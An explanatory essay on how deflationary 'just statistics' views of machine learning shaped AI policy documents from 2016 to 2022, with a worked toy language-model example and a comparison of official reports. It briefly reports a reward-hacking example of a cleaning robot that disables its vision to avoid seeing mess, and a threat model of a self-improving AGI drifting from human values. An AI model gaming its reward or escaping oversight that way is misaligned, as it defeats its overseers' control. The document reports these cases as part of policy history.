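# How deflationary views of machine learning shaped early AI policy, and how they aged

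## What does it mean to say that machine learning is "just statistics"?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer as older software does. Face recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. Between about 2016 and 2022, many researchers, and many of the officials drafting the first AI policies, held the deflationary view that machine-learning systems only find statistical patterns and have no understanding, reasoning or aims of their own. Some concluded that lawmakers should focus on discrimination and other present harms and leave aside systems that act beyond human control.

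Someone who says "it is just statistics, it does not understand anything" may be making up to four claims at once. The *mechanism claim* is that the systems work by fitting statistical patterns in data. The *understanding claim* is that they do not grasp the meaning of what they process. The *capability forecast* is a prediction of what they will or will not be able to do, and by when. The *priority inference* is the step from any of these claims to a ranking of the risks that policy should address. Judging any of the four requires knowing what the statistics consist of.

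### Learning from examples

Suppose engineers want a program that reads handwritten digits. They collect thousands of images and label each with the digit it shows. Each image enters a *neural network*, a stack of layers of simple calculations, in which the strength of every connection is an adjustable number, or *parameter*. John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, described the training in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The calculations start out random, so the first answer is wrong. The training procedure compares it with the right answer, then works backwards, adjusting the calculations so that the answer comes out slightly closer. It repeats this with other examples, 50,000 or 100,000 times. The result is a mapping from inputs to outputs.

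A language model learns in a similar way, except that nobody has to write labels. Ordinary text already contains the right answer, namely the word that comes next. A toy version needs only three sentences of training data:

- the dog chased the cat
- the cat chased the mouse
- the cat slept

Counting which word follows which, and dividing each count by the total for its row, gives a complete model.

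| After this word | comes | with probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat (3 times), dog (1), mouse (1) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| cat | chased (1), slept (1), end of sentence (1) | 0.33 each |
| chased | the (2) | 1 |
| dog | chased (1) | 1 |
| mouse, slept | end of sentence (1 each) | 1 |

To measure how good the predictions are, engineers compute a *loss* for each word:

loss = −ln(the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next)

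The loss for each word is −ln of the probability the model assigned to it, so a word with probability 1 has a loss of 0. For example, the sentence "the cat chased the dog" does not appear in the training text. After the opening "the", the model makes four predictions, and the words that actually follow have probabilities 0.6, 0.33, 1 and 0.2. The losses are 0.51, 1.10, 0 and 1.61, which average 0.80. Training minimizes this average on the training text, and for a model that looks only at word pairs, the simple counts already achieve that.

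The toy model has two weaknesses. It gives "the cat chased the mouse" exactly the same loss as "the cat chased the dog", because it uses only the previous word to predict the next, and "dog" and "mouse" are equally likely after "the". It also gives "the dog slept" a probability of zero, and therefore an infinite loss, because "slept" never follows "dog" in the training data. An old fix is to add one to every count. There are seven possible continuations (six words and the end of the sentence), so "slept" after "dog" now gets a probability of 1/8 and a loss of 2.08. But the nonsensical "dog the" also gets 1/8, because the table cannot use the fact that dogs are like cats and that a cat slept.

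A large language model has the same task and loss as the toy model, but almost everything else is different. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, which covers both the toy and GPT-3, the model OpenAI presented in 2020. Counting models usually looked back five words or fewer, while the *Transformer*, the network design behind GPT-3, takes in far longer stretches and can produce text that seems coherent over several paragraphs. A network turns each word into a list of numbers instead of keeping a table of counts. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists, so examples of a sleeping cat do raise the odds of a sleeping dog. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 570 gigabytes of text. To lower the loss on so much varied writing, a model has to fit any regularity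 that helps to predict the next word, which can include grammar, the course of an argument or the result of a sum. Developers now usually train the model further to follow instructions, so predicting existing text is no longer its only training.

The mechanism claim is therefore true of GPT-3 in much the same sense as it is true of the toy, but it is less clear how much anyone can learn about GPT-3 from it.

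### The systems of 2017 to 2020

The experts who shaped the deflationary view saw much weaker systems than today's. The network that set off the boom in 2012 learned from roughly a million images to sort pictures into about a thousand categories. By 2017 similar methods worked well for speech recognition, and a DeepMind system met or beat human experts at many Atari video games. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) collected a number of failures that were strange and easy to provoke. When researchers at Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the game Breakout, a more advanced successor to DeepMind's system could no longer play properly. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. An image classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Facebook launched a general-purpose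 assistant called M in 2015 and later limited it to a few chores such as calendar entries.

Language models improved quickly after that, but the improvement was hard to interpret. BERT, a Google model, posted record results on tests of language understanding. Yet Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cited an experiment by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in which BERT's good score on a test of argument comprehension dropped to chance once the test no longer contained words that hinted at the answers. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Four of its five replies gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number.

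In 2018, sceptics were describing what anyone could observe, but by early 2021 the evidence was mixed. The largest models had grown from BERT's 340 million parameters to 1.57 trillion in about two years, and Bender and colleagues themselves noted that Transformers, unlike an earlier type of network, kept benefiting from more parameters and data.

### Where the view came from

Judea Pearl gave the mechanism claim its most quotable form. Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that the achievements of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) "amount to just curve fitting". He also presented the technical argument behind the phrase to specialists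 that year in a conference keynote, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together in the data, and each is evidence for the other. That association alone does not show that the storm moves the needle, or that pushing the needle down will not bring a storm. To answer questions about interventions ("What if we ban cigarettes?"), a machine needs a causal model as well as the associations. Pearl calls this a mathematical fact, and it is one for passive observation, but it does not settle what a system can learn from text in which people report their experiments, or from acting and watching the result.

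Pearl was not pessimistic about AI. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "very impressed" because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He also expected that robots would have free will.

In 1997 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy these and some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so a network that had never seen a final 1 copied 15 (1111) as 14 (1110). Two decades later Marcus thought most of deep learning's troubles were extensions of this one. He argued that the networks interpolate between their examples and fail outside them, and that deep learning is "just a statistical technique" which, like all such techniques, suffers when its assumptions do not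 hold. He listed ten limits, including the need for huge amounts of data, weak transfer to new situations, and no built-in grasp of cause and effect, and qualified nine of the ten headings with the words "thus far". His remedy was to combine networks with the older kind of AI that manipulates symbols by rule. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list with the survey by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI in an earlier round of the same argument.

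Launchbury's account was the closest to government. He divided AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote down their knowledge as rules, as in tax software. The second is statistical learning, whose neural networks he called "spreadsheets on steroids" with minimal ability to reason. They perform impressively on average but are unreliable in individual cases. He illustrated this with a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with 99% certainty after a distortion no human would notice. A third wave, still to come, would build models that explain the world. In Galois' *John Launchbury*, the abstract of a later talk, he dates the scheme to 2015 and says it served partly to put his office's research portfolio into context. The second wave's limits were therefore also an argument for funding the third. The scheme moved up the hierarchy, appearing in *Powerful But Limited*,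 a slide presentation by DARPA's director Arati Prabhakar, and in testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019).

Launchbury's article mentions a new ship that can spend a couple of months at sea without human direction as one application of second-wave technology. The example matters for later arguments about control because Launchbury rightly saw no tension between minimal ability to reason and a great deal of autonomy.

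Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University gave the most precise argument for the understanding claim. They use *form* for anything observable in language, such as ink, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand is to recover i from e. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A language model's training data contain only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model lacks an adequate signal for learning the pairs, however much text it processes.

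In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A, and one day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write such things, and A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

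Much here depends on how understanding is defined. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which counts Bender and Koller as deflationists about semantic understanding, objects that arguments meant to debunk claims of mind in language models repeatedly beg the question. The objection has some force here. Someone who thinks that understanding a word means using it and reasoning with it correctly has no reason to accept that it requires recovering intents, and may suspect that the octopus failed only because it had not overheard enough about bears. Bender and Koller answer that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But that assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise, which is the point in dispute.

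"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took up this argument the following year. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", with no reference to meaning. But most of the paper is about costs and harms. Text on the web over-represents some people. GPT-2's training data, for example, came from links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages by and for LGBTQ people. Fluent text misleads because readers instinctively assume that somebody meant it. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It treats the models'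 lack of understanding as a source of danger, not reassurance. Its closing list of dangers includes stereotyping, denigration, extremism, wrongful arrest, environmental damage and financial cost, but not systems that escape their operators' control.

### How the four claims come apart

That a model only fits curves to data does not imply that it cannot understand language. Bender and Koller's argument against understanding depends on what the training data contain, not on how the model is fitted to them. They allow that a model could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with photographs or other links to the world, and such a model would still fit curves in the same way.

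A system's lack of understanding does not set a fixed limit on what it can do. Bender and Koller discussed systems that had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They concluded that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, accurate translation would turn out not to require understanding. Elsewhere they did predict limits, including that the octopus in their thought experiment would eventually give itself away. They also thought simple arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM" (language model), a prediction that later models refuted. Such predictions need their own evidence, and they can fail without changing the definition of understanding.

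The last step, from forecast to priorities, does not follow. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) recounts an exchange in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI which nobody will build within 25 years is not worth attention now. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, replied that it can be. One can accept Etzioni's date and still agree with Dafoe and Russell, because the choice depends on how bad the outcome would be and how long the preparations would take. Marcus remarked in a parenthesis, without giving an argument, that apocalyptic fears seemed for now to be the "stuff of science fiction".

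### Why people said it

Marcus, like Bender and Koller, wanted above all to correct hype. He feared another "AI winter", like the collapse of funding and interest that followed a damning British report in 1973, and he worried that the field would put all its effort into one kind of model. Bender and Koller objected to colleagues who wrote that a model "understands" a sentence, and to the newspapers that repeated it. Baum adds that many AI researchers regarded long-term predictions as untestable, and that some avoided work on advanced future AI because they feared for their professional respectability.

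Other critics wanted to draw attention to people whom automated systems were already harming. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that worry about superhuman machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to racial bias in software that American courts use to assess defendants. In the passage Baum quotes, she does not say whether machines understand anything, and her argument would be as strong if they did, because it rests on the harm.

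The view was also useful to companies. If a product is only statistics, existing software law may seem sufficient and a new regulator unnecessary. This is an inference from companies' interests, so it deserves less weight than the aims that Marcus or Bender stated openly. Companies also had a commercial interest in making large promises. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worry about future AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Around the same time, he wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. The sharpest version of the deflationary view did not favour light rules. Bender and colleagues told developers to collect no more data than they could document, called the imitation of human beings a "bright line in ethical AI development", and asked what policies could effectively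 regulate the use of synthetic text.

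## What did policy documents say about AI between 2016 and 2022?

Governments started writing seriously about AI in 2016. Two of the first reports, one from the White House and one from a House of Commons committee, are dated 12 October of that year. Both described machine learning as statistics, but they drew different conclusions about which risks mattered.

### October 2016: Washington and Westminster

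The White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. *Preparing for the Future* drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses. It called modern machine learning "a statistical process" and claimed only in passing that such systems lack understanding. The claim came in a discussion of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The council observed that the model had no concept of race and no grasp of the history behind the insult. It proposed wider testing, with people checking the results.

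The council gave more space to a forecast of AI's capabilities. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles one task or domain, from general AI (now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote in the covering letter that machines with broad intelligence at or above the human level were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. The main text put general AI "at least decades" away, citing a consensus of private-sector experts.

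The council was less sure in its footnotes, where it noted that expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. One review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another had looked at 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which were that general AI would arrive within 20 years. This record is a reason to distrust confident predictions that general AI is far off, as well as predictions that it is near.

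The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on later ones.

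That argument does not depend on the 20-year forecast. If the policies coincide, they do so even when general AI is five years away. The argument fails, however distant the risk is, if some measure makes sense only against the graver risk, such as requiring government approval before a company trains a very powerful model. The council asserted the overlap without comparing particular measures.

The council set aside superintelligence but kept unintended behaviour by ordinary systems on its agenda. It quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the workshops and later co-founded Anthropic. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of mess might disable its own vision so that it sees no mess. The council wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that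 it is safe and controllable. It told federal agencies to check the fairness and effectiveness of systems that help decide about individuals, and it called for a mature field of AI safety engineering. It also wanted officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. Researchers had suggested several, including a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does, and a translation model that can apply what it learned from English and Spanish to writing Russian poetry.

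The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) described AI as "a set of statistical tools and algorithms" that together form intelligent software for a single task. The committee took this wording from written evidence by Transpolitica, a group that promotes transhumanist ideas in politics and has no record of playing down technology. The report also said that translation programs "do not 'understand' language in the same way as a human" and do not comprehend the meaning of what they translate.

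The committee made the claim about understanding more firmly than the White House did, but never used it to rank the risks. It offered no forecast, and recorded a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". It asked for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the technology. It also wanted steps against bias and methods to verify that systems do not behave in unwanted or unpredictable ways.

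### Early 2017: the Pentagon's advisers and two dissenting texts

The bluntest dismissal came three months later, in JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, often in secret. The Defense Department had asked them to explain recent advances in AI and assess whether these brought AGI any closer. The people who briefed them in June 2016 included John Launchbury of DARPA, who gave the talk about "spreadsheets on steroids" that he later published, and Stuart Russell, who discussed the prospects for general intelligence.

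JASON wrote that the "existential threats" Hawking and Elon Musk saw in AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that these fears came from predictions about AGI, a small research area, and that deep learning was advancing one domain at a time and showed no sign of setting off a similar revolution in AGI. JASON cited no survey of computer scientists and relied instead on a Stanford panel of prominent AI researchers. The panel had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat, which is a narrower finding because a threat can be real without being imminent.

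JASON also distinguished two meanings of "autonomy". One is freedom of will, including the ability to set one's own goals, and the other is the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings, as in "automatic". JASON held that existing weapons had only the second kind and were "in no sense a step" towards the first. One of its examples was a South Korean sentry robot that asks people for a spoken password and can fire rubber bullets or lethal ammunition at those who get it wrong. The distinction is sound, but it offers little reassurance about autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system takes consequential actions its operators did not intend or cannot stop. A sentry with no goals of its own can still kill someone if it fails to recognize a correct password.

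JASON's scientists recognised much of this danger. They judged deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and accountability, because very large networks fail in ways that people have little intuition for. They wrote that machine learning is "intrinsically statistical" and therefore concluded that the military should write error rates into its requirements and test systems beyond the boundary of expected behaviour.

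JASON was also careful about setting upper limits on what deep learning could do. One of its illustrations was a street scene with an accordion player. No machine of the time could discuss whether a bystander would put money in the player's tip bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage this with a broad enough data set.

JASON recommended only a "modest" portfolio of research on AGI. It also recommended significant support for AI that augments human performance, and work to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline. A Defense Department spokesperson said in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that officials read and carefully consider all such advice. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first drew attention to the report, told the magazine that JASON's work is "purely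 advisory" but often influential. The report is therefore better evidence of the advice the Pentagon received than of what it did.

That same January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The participants drew up principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Many concern familiar matters such as privacy, transparency and shared benefits. But under one principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because experts do not agree. Under another, efforts against catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact".

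This is also an inference about what to prioritize, but it reaches the opposite conclusion from JASON's. Expected impact is probability multiplied by harm, so a small chance of an enormous harm can take priority over more likely but smaller harms. The principles did not bind any government, although California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

The European Parliament departed furthest from the deflationary view. In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, Parliament accepted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It also reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less the law can treat it as simply someone's tool, which leaves open who should pay for the damage it causes. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. It thought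 the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

The proposal for electronic persons drew scorn. Motherboard had already cited the debate as a case of politicians confusing robotics with AI, and in 2018 more than 150 experts wrote to the Commission that the proposal overrated even the most advanced robots. They had a point about the robots of the day, but liability for a machine that acts unpredictably is a legal problem even when the machine isn't intelligent.

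### 2018 and 2019: ethics and definitions

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose brief was to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, published *AI in the UK* in 2018. Its summary said that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The summary's one sentence on superintelligence said that the committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a response from the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, quoted the passage and objected to what the committee had left out. It asked what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and named Stephen Hawking first.

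The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) reports that the peers advised putting ethics at the centre of AI's development and use. Rutland, in the Imperial College London news item *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, quotes one of their demands, that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people". This demand is hard to reconcile with the word "mundane". The committee, which also criticised the British definition of an autonomous weapon, evidently thought that machines short of superintelligence could raise questions of control too.

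A month later the Commons committee reused its 2016 definition in *Algorithms in decision-making*, published on 23 May 2018. The report again described AI as a set of statistical tools, but left out the words about a single task. Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science had proposed the inquiry. She asked how far algorithms worsen or reduce biases, and said people needed to be able to understand and challenge the decisions algorithms make. The MPs wanted the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to put these issues at the top of its agenda and report to Parliament every year. Mathisen's concerns, like Kate Crawford's, depend on the harm rather than on how AI is defined, so the definition does little to explain why the committee concentrated on bias.

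In the spring of 2019, soon after the European Commission's expert group issued its ethics guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its own AI principles. The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that serves "human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with "varying levels of autonomy". *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition with approval.

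That wording is neutral on whether AI is statistics and whether it understands anything. Only "human-defined" comes close to the deflationary view, since it leaves no room for a system to have its own aims. A definition like this can survive large changes in the technology because it depends on what a system does to its surroundings, not on how it works inside. The OECD's principles call for fairness, transparency, accountability and systems that stay robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle.

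The other body was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which issued the Beijing AI Principles together with leading Chinese universities, research institutes and companies. Much of the text resembles the OECD's, but under the heading of long-term planning the signatories also encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. They did not predict when such systems might arrive and, like the participants at Asilomar, treated uncertainty as a reason to begin the research.

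Washington's forecasts for general AI became, if anything, more distant between 2016 and 2019. In 2016, before BERT and GPT-2, the White House wrote that it was "at least decades" away. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) told members of Congress that machine learning "involves statistical algorithms that replicate human cognitive tasks" and that experts generally agreed general AI was "many decades" away. Spending on narrow AI grew despite these forecasts. According to the same passage, the Defense Department's unclassified investment in AI rose from just over $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020.

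### 2021 and 2022: one government takes AGI seriously

By 2021 lawmakers had begun to move from principles to legislation, and in April the European Commission proposed its AI Act. In September the British government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that deals mostly with investment, skills and the adoption of AI by business. In a short passage unlike any in earlier British government papers on AI, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), meaning AGI whose goals do not match those of people. It acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but added that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field.

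The practical commitment was small. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across government departments on assessing long-term risks. But the passage reverses the White House's 2016 position on one point, because it makes an uncertain and possibly distant danger a task for officials now.

Two months later the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the government, published *Opgave AI* (*Mission AI*). The council called AI a "system technology" that, like electricity or the combustion engine, takes decades to spread through a society. It set five tasks, the first of which was to "demystify" AI by replacing inflated hopes and doom scenarios with knowledge of what the systems can do. The other four concerned the settings in which people use AI, the involvement of citizens, regulation and the country's international position.

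In 2021, the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) offered the most constructive version of the deflationary view. It regarded talk of a robot uprising as a distraction, but it expected AI to matter as much as electricity and concluded that the state had a great deal to do. It wanted public registers of the algorithms that authorities use, so that citizens could examine them, and a centre within government to coordinate AI policy. However, its effort to demystify AI assumed a fairly settled picture of what AI could do, when that picture was changing quickly.

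The last major texts of the period came out in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November. One was from the European Parliament's AIDA committee, which had spent two years on AI policy, and the other was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### How common was the view?

These documents are prominent but not a representative sample, so they cannot show how widespread the deflationary view was. Krafft and colleagues came closest to measuring this, although they were studying whether policymakers and researchers mean the same thing by "AI". They sorted definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which separates definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they compare machines with humans or with an ideal, such as correct inference or success at a given goal. Deutsche Telekom's definition, "the imitation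 of human intelligence processes by machines", counts as human thinking. The European Commission's definition, about systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve specific goals, counts as ideal behaviour.

The team surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019, recruiting them mainly through professional and university mailing lists. In the first survey, 98 researchers judged whether six technologies rely on AI. Most said yes to Siri (93%), number plate readers (80%), software that compares police booking photographs (74%) and the Roomba vacuum cleaner (60%). Only 11% said yes to an infrared camera, and nobody did to binoculars. Just 18 people wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions were of the ideal type. Because this sample was so small, the second survey asked 86 researchers to choose from four ready-made definitions, and 65% picked one of the ideal type.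 The team repeated both surveys with researchers it reached through social media and personal contacts, and the results were similar.

Krafft and colleagues analysed 40 English-language documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit research organisation. They chose those with "artificial intelligence" in the title, which came from governments, companies and campaign groups. Fifteen of the documents (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI to human thought or behaviour. By a cruder measure, policy definitions also referred to humans more often, with the word "human" appearing in 62% of them but only 28% of researchers' definitions.

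By these counts, most official definitions compared AI to people rather than describing a technique, which complicates the claim that deflationary language dominated policy. Microsoft wrote of machines "capable of learning from experience, much as people do". Researchers, by contrast, preferred sober, functional wording. Where a document never defined AI, its priorities can hardly have come from a definition.

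However, the scheme was not designed to detect the deflationary view, and it has no category for the mechanism claim. A definition can be deflationary and also compare machines with humans, as the Commons committee's does. Krafft and colleagues count it as a comparison with humans because its "statistical tools" simulate human learning and reasoning. The 57% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the documents described AI as statistics.

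Krafft and colleagues worried about the opposite error, that regulators who rely on human-like definitions may neglect systems already in use, such as number plate readers. They argued that such definitions best describe hypothetical future machines. But they did not count what the documents recommended, and the Commons report of 2018 does not fit their prediction. It defines AI by comparison with humans, but its chapters deal with data, bias and accountability. Definitions look like a poor guide to a document's priorities, whichever effect one expects them to have.

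The first survey also asked researchers which issues were relevant to AI research and development. Oppression and discrimination got 83% agreement, economic inequality 82%, and an existential threat to humanity 42%. Respondents rated each issue separately, so the figures do not show how they would have divided money or attention among the issues. Still, the order matches the emphasis of most official reports.

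The 42% figure is also in tension with JASON's remark about what "most computer scientists" thought. The comparison is loose, because JASON was writing two years earlier about computer scientists in general, and a researcher can consider a risk relevant while finding Musk's account of it uninformed. But the figure suggests that the field was more divided than JASON's remark to the Pentagon implied.

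The table sets out which of the four claims each document makes and what its authors recommended.

| Document | Claims | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Mechanism; understanding (in passing); forecast: general AI "at least decades" away; priority: superintelligence should have "little impact" | Fairness checks, safety engineering, monitoring of milestones |
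| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Mechanism; understanding | A standing Commission on AI, verification, steps against bias |
| JASON, January 2017 | Mechanism; forecast: no sign of a revolution in AGI; priority: existential fears "uninformed" | Modest AGI research, better engineering and testing |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Priority: effort in proportion to expected impact | Planning for catastrophic risks |
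| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Forecast: AI may surpass human intellect in the long term | Insurance, registration, possible "electronic persons" |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | Priority: real risks are "far more mundane" | Ethics at the centre; no autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive |
| Commons report on algorithms (UK Parliament), May 2018 | Mechanism | A data ethics centre that deals with bias and accountability |
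| OECD principles, May 2019 | None of the four; objectives are "human-defined" | Fairness, transparency, safety, accountability |
| Beijing principles, May 2019 | Priority: study long-term risks now | Research on AGI and superintelligence |
| Congressional Research Service, November 2019 | Mechanism; forecast: general AI "many decades" away | None in the passage on general AI |
| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Priority: take non-aligned AGI seriously | Assessment of long-term risks across government |
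| WRR report, November 2021 | Priority: dispel both hype and doom | Algorithm registers, a coordination centre |

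## How did the "no understanding" argument move distant risks out of two European texts?

Comparing a document's drafts reveals more about its priorities than reading its definitions does, because a reader can see which premises stayed and which conclusions changed. Two European bodies published drafts of their main texts on AI. One was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The other was the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which worked from 2020 to 2022.

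Both bodies started from the limits of current AI, but only AIDA claimed, in its first draft, that AI does not understand what it does. In its passage on distant risks, the expert group wrote just that AI was narrow, and its glossary described AI systems as "interpreting" data and "reasoning" about it.

### Section 5.5 of the expert group's draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons and, in section 5.5, "potential longer-term concerns". The group's members had not agreed on how worrying any of these were. They said so at the head of the list and again above section 5.5, which they called "highly controversial".

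The members began Section 5.5 by conceding to the sceptics that all current AI is "still domain-specific" and needs trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. They then named three possibilities that seemed to belong to "the very distant future" and explained each in a footnote. AI systems might become conscious, in which case they could suffer on a large scale and might deserve rights. They might become moral agents that reach their own ethical judgements and act on them, which would make it harder to hold people responsible. Or someone might build an AGI that develops more powerful successors without supervision. Such an AGI could lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same from one generation to the next. According to the footnote, this danger does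 not yet apply to current systems.

The argument has four steps:

1. Current AI works only in particular domains, and people have to set its targets.
2. Self-improving AGI and the other two possibilities may be very improbable, but some of them could do very great harm.
3. An assessment of risk has to weigh the size of a harm as well as its probability.
4. Therefore Europe should keep these possibilities in view and invest resources in reducing the uncertainty about them.

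The first step does not support the conclusion. It explains why the probability looks low today, but the members then argued that a low probability does not settle the matter. They also left out a premise the argument needs, that research begun in 2018 would teach people much about machines nobody knew how to build. Someone who accepts the first three steps can still doubt this. The Asilomar principle that efforts against catastrophic risks should match their expected impact needs a similar premise.

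The members were also inconsistent about probability. They suggested that it "may from today's perspective be very low", but wrote in their last footnote, on rare events of great impact ("black swans"), that scientific methods cannot compute the probability of such an event. If that is so, they had no basis for calling it very low. A sceptic could also object that the same reasoning would justify research into every imaginable catastrophe. The footnote on AGI is the best answer, because it describes a specific way in which a self-improving system could go wrong.

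### What the group published in April 2019

The consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the comments were as divided over AGI and artificial moral agents as the group itself. No other point caused as much discussion, and the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most of them accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether those risks included AGI and artificial moral agents.

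The final text appeared on 8 April. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises its seven requirements, which include human oversight, a fallback plan, and the avoidance of unfair bias. The group therefore still asked for control over ordinary AI systems.

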